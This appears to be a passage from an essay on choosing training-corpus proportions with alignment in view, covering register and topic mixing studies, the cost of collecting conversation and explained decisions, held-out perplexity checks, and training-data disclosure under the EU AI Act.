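Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, used a classifier to sort English web text by register. They trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of a single register and tested them on nine benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. Almost every single-register model did worse than one trained on the unsorted mix, the exception being the model trained on text that was both instructive and informational. Models trained on descriptions, how-to guides or opinion pieces also did well, while the one trained on news did surprisingly poorly.

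The researchers then combined registers in equal shares. The best combination consisted of how-to guides, descriptions, the instructive-informational hybrid and opinion, and it beat FineWeb. Removing opinion lowered the score considerably. Adding forum discussion also lowered it, and the score stayed low when they added interviews and speeches as well. Those additions reduced every other register's share, from a fifth to a sixth and then to a seventh, so the new text may have lowered the score only by displacing text that was more useful for the tests.

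In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) searched for the best shares instead of setting them equal. They sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and comment sections. For each scheme they trained 512 tiny models and, much as the Olmo 3 team did, used the results to predict the best mix. They optimized for MMLU's academic questions and for HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending to a description of everyday activity. Larger models trained on the resulting mix averaged 54.6% over nine tests, compared with 51.6% for the original proportions. Combining the mix with FineWeb-Edu's quality filter raised the average to 56.2%, from 54.2% with the filter alone.

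The best shares depended heavily on the test. The best mix for MMLU had much more science and technology, while the best for HellaSwag had more about hobbies, home and fashion. Social IQa, which tests reasoning about social situations, was the only one of the nine tests whose score fell under the combined mix, from 49.9% to 49.3%. That drop is too small to mean much by itself, but it shows that a mix can look like a clear improvement on average without improving social reasoning, the tested subject closest to conduct.

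Wettig and colleagues also measured how much of a quality filter's benefit comes from the mix of topics and formats it implicitly sets. They copied the mix that FineWeb-Edu's filter produces but picked pages at random within each category, which gave 84% of the filter's average gain. The same method gave only 35% for the DCLM filter, so that filter must rely more on differences between pages of the same kind.

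Both studies chose text for benchmark scores, and a developer who followed Myntti and colleagues exactly would drop forums and speech. Scores on science questions would be a strange reason to drop them from a corpus meant to teach a model how people treat each other. Myntti and colleagues make a similar point about song lyrics, which did badly on benchmarks that don't test poetry writing.

A test of values could reuse much of this method. Wettig and colleagues scored their tiny models by how much probability the models gave to the correct answer, which works even when a model is too weak to answer questions. Researchers could write situations in which acting well requires a sacrifice, add a good and a bad continuation to each, and measure how strongly models trained on each mix favour the good one. OpenAI's experiment gives reason to doubt that such choices predict how models behave in realistic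 settings, so researchers would also have to train larger models on the most promising mixes, give them all the same post-training, and observe what they do in long conversations and agent tasks.

The test would also have to keep the quality of the writing and the number of passes the same across mixes, or it would measure those instead. To have an 80% chance of telling a misconduct rate of 10% from one of 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 situations per model. They would also need several training runs per mix to allow for chance differences between runs. Somebody must also write the good continuations, so searching for the best shares would move the value judgement from the corpus to the test.

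### Filling a thin stratum

The developer wants conversation and explained decisions to reach 1% of the corpus each. At four passes, each needs 2.5 billion unique tokens.

Transcribed speech is the most faithful source of conversation and the hardest to get. The British National Corpus obtained about 32,000 words from each recruit. If three words make four tokens, the missing 2.4 billion tokens are 1.8 billion words, which would take about 56,000 recruits at the same rate. All of them would need consent from the people they talk to. Knight and colleagues needed more than 180 transcribers for a Welsh corpus with under three million words of speech. Every transcriber had to pass a test, and the team checked a random quarter of the work. The team also told transcribers not to correct non-standard speech, and had to resist a tendency to use formal written Welsh instead. Speech-recognition software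 would be far cheaper, but it could also standardize dialect, and nobody would notice without similar checks.

Licensing archives is quicker. Publishers supplied the Welsh team with recent novels, and two broadcasters provided programmes, workplace emails and newsletters under contract. However, the language that organisations own is mostly public. The Welsh corpus ended up with 750,000 words of broadcast speech, more than the 600,000 planned for the media, but far less private conversation than planned. The corpus used by Myntti and colleagues has about 32 billion tokens of interviews and speeches, which would fill the developer's stratum many times over, but interviews with politicians are a poor substitute for private conversations between friends.

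Commissioned writing suits the explained decisions better. A developer can ask for situations that people rarely write about, such as returning extra change when nobody was looking, and ask the writers for their reasons. Paid writers may well describe themselves as better than they are. That is a serious fault in a record of behaviour but a smaller one in text meant to show good reasoning. The main obstacle is cost. At an assumed ten cents a word, the 1.6 billion missing tokens (about 1.2 billion words) would cost $120 million.

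Defining the stratum more broadly would cost the developer less. Sedova and colleagues compared training on the best 1% of pages with training on the best 10%. After 30 billion tokens, the model trained on the broader selection had a loss of 2.33 on the target text, compared with 2.80 for the model trained on the narrow one, because the narrow selection had been repeated too many times. The developer could similarly accept memoirs and long interviews about past choices, and commission writing only for situations they don't cover.

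Developers can generate unlimited synthetic text at low cost, which completely solves the repetition problem. But because a model writes it, filling the conversation stratum with invented dialogue would produce a corpus that is nominally 1% conversation but contains no more information about how people talk. The case for synthetic text is much stronger for documents about how an AI should behave, because no human record of this exists.

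After collecting what it can afford, including 400 million tokens of new conversation from about 9,400 recruits, the developer arrives at this plan.

| Stratum | Unique tokens | Passes | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 3,000 billion | 0.16 | 47.4% |
| Technical text and code | 700 billion | 0.36 | 25.0% |
| Books | 200 billion | 0.75 | 15.0% |
| Forums | 98 billion | 1 | 9.8% |
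| Explained decisions | 2.5 billion | 4 | 1.0% |
| Synthetic documents about AI conduct | 10 billion | 1 | 1.0% |
| Letters and messages | 1.5 billion | 4 | 0.6% |
| Recorded conversation | 0.5 billion | 4 | 0.2% |

The small shares depend on how much text the developer could collect and on the cap on passes. The large shares are judgement calls, and no experiment has yet shown whether 25% technical text leads to better conduct than 15%.

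Conversation is still only 0.2% of the corpus, far below its share of the language. A linguist could correct for this by weighting the results afterwards, but a developer can't do that with a trained network because the shares have already affected its predictions. The developer has to rely on the prompt to bring out the right register, which works only if the model has learned that register well.

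### Checking and revising the plan

A developer can measure how well a model has learned each stratum by testing it on text kept out of training. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) does this for 546 kinds of English text and code, usually with at least 100,000 tokens of each. It compares six models that differ only in their training corpus. The models trained on Common Crawl alone did not improve consistently at predicting some kinds of text as training went on, and an average over all text would have hidden this.

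A perplexity of 14 means that a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. One model in the study scored 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another that should have been similar. Magnusson and colleagues point out that such collections can differ in how their compilers processed the text, so the developer should check the formatting before attributing a high score to the proportions of the training corpus.

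Conversation will also have a higher perplexity than legal boilerplate, however much conversation the corpus contains, because it is less predictable. A fairer comparison is between the model's perplexity on conversation and that of a reference model trained on far more conversation. If the two perplexities are close, more conversation would add little.

Magnusson and colleagues warn against assuming that a model which fits a community's language has the skills that community values. For alignment, the gap between fit and desired behaviour is even wider. A model that predicts hateful forum posts well has learned what it needs to recognise them, but its prediction score doesn't measure whether it would write them for a user. The developer therefore also needs to test how the finished assistant behaves, and should repeat the tests after some harmless fine-tuning, because such fine-tuning weakened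 the safety training in several of the experiments on filtered and relabelled text.

Small trials can mislead about which proportions to use. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out that a trial and a full run with identical proportions can repeat scarce text very different numbers of times. In a trial with 10 billion tokens, the conversation stratum's 0.2% share is 20 million tokens, so the model would read only a small part of the stratum, and only once. The full run reads all of it four times. To match that repetition, the trial should draw its 20 million tokens from a pool of five million.

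If the trial shows that the fit to held-out conversation improves for two passes and then gets worse, the developer could lower conversation's share or move it to the end of training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) supports the second option for very small collections. With 300 million tokens of music data, mixing the data in from the start helped at every training length tested. With 3 million or 30 million tokens and long training, saving the data for a later stage worked better. In a midtraining run of 100 billion tokens, two passes over the 500 million tokens of conversation would make up 1% of the text.

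Developers can revise the shares during pretraining. *Gaperon* (2025), which trained a set of English and French models, used up to six successive mixes and gradually replaced web pages with more specialised text. This saves computing, but it makes it hard to separate the effect of a mix from the effect of its position in the sequence.

### Who sets the weights, and what they disclose

The Gaperon team chose its weights by hand, whereas the Olmo 3 team chose many of its weights by searching for the best benchmark scores. The Brown corpus came closer to a public procedure, with shares based on the opinions of six scholars. A developer could combine these approaches by having a panel that includes people from the communities in the corpus decide its purpose and strata and set a minimum share for each stratum. Engineers would then search within those limits for the mix that produces the most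 capable model. Minimum shares for small strata take up little of the training, since 0.2% for conversation leaves 99.8% for everything else.

Outsiders can judge such decisions only if they can see them. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. In the template, providers list the main public datasets and state whether they licensed private data, used data from their own users, or trained on synthetic text. They must also list the top 10% of scraped internet domains by the amount of content taken, though small companies can list fewer.

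This is enough for a newspaper to find out whether a developer scraped its site heavily, which fits the template's emphasis on copyright, but it is much less useful for judging representation. Providers report the amount of text in broad bands, one of which runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, and they don't have to give the weight of each source in training. Two developers with the same sources could file nearly identical summaries even if forums made up 1% of one's training and 20% of the other's.

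A disclosure meant for alignment would state the corpus's purpose, define each stratum, and identify who chose the weights. It would also report how much of each stratum the filters removed and which parts a model wrote. Gaperon shows that publishing exact weights is practical, but weights are hard to interpret without the number of unique tokens in each stratum. If conversation makes up 0.2% of a trillion-token corpus, for example, the weight alone doesn't show whether the model read 500 million tokens four times or 20 million tokens a hundred times.
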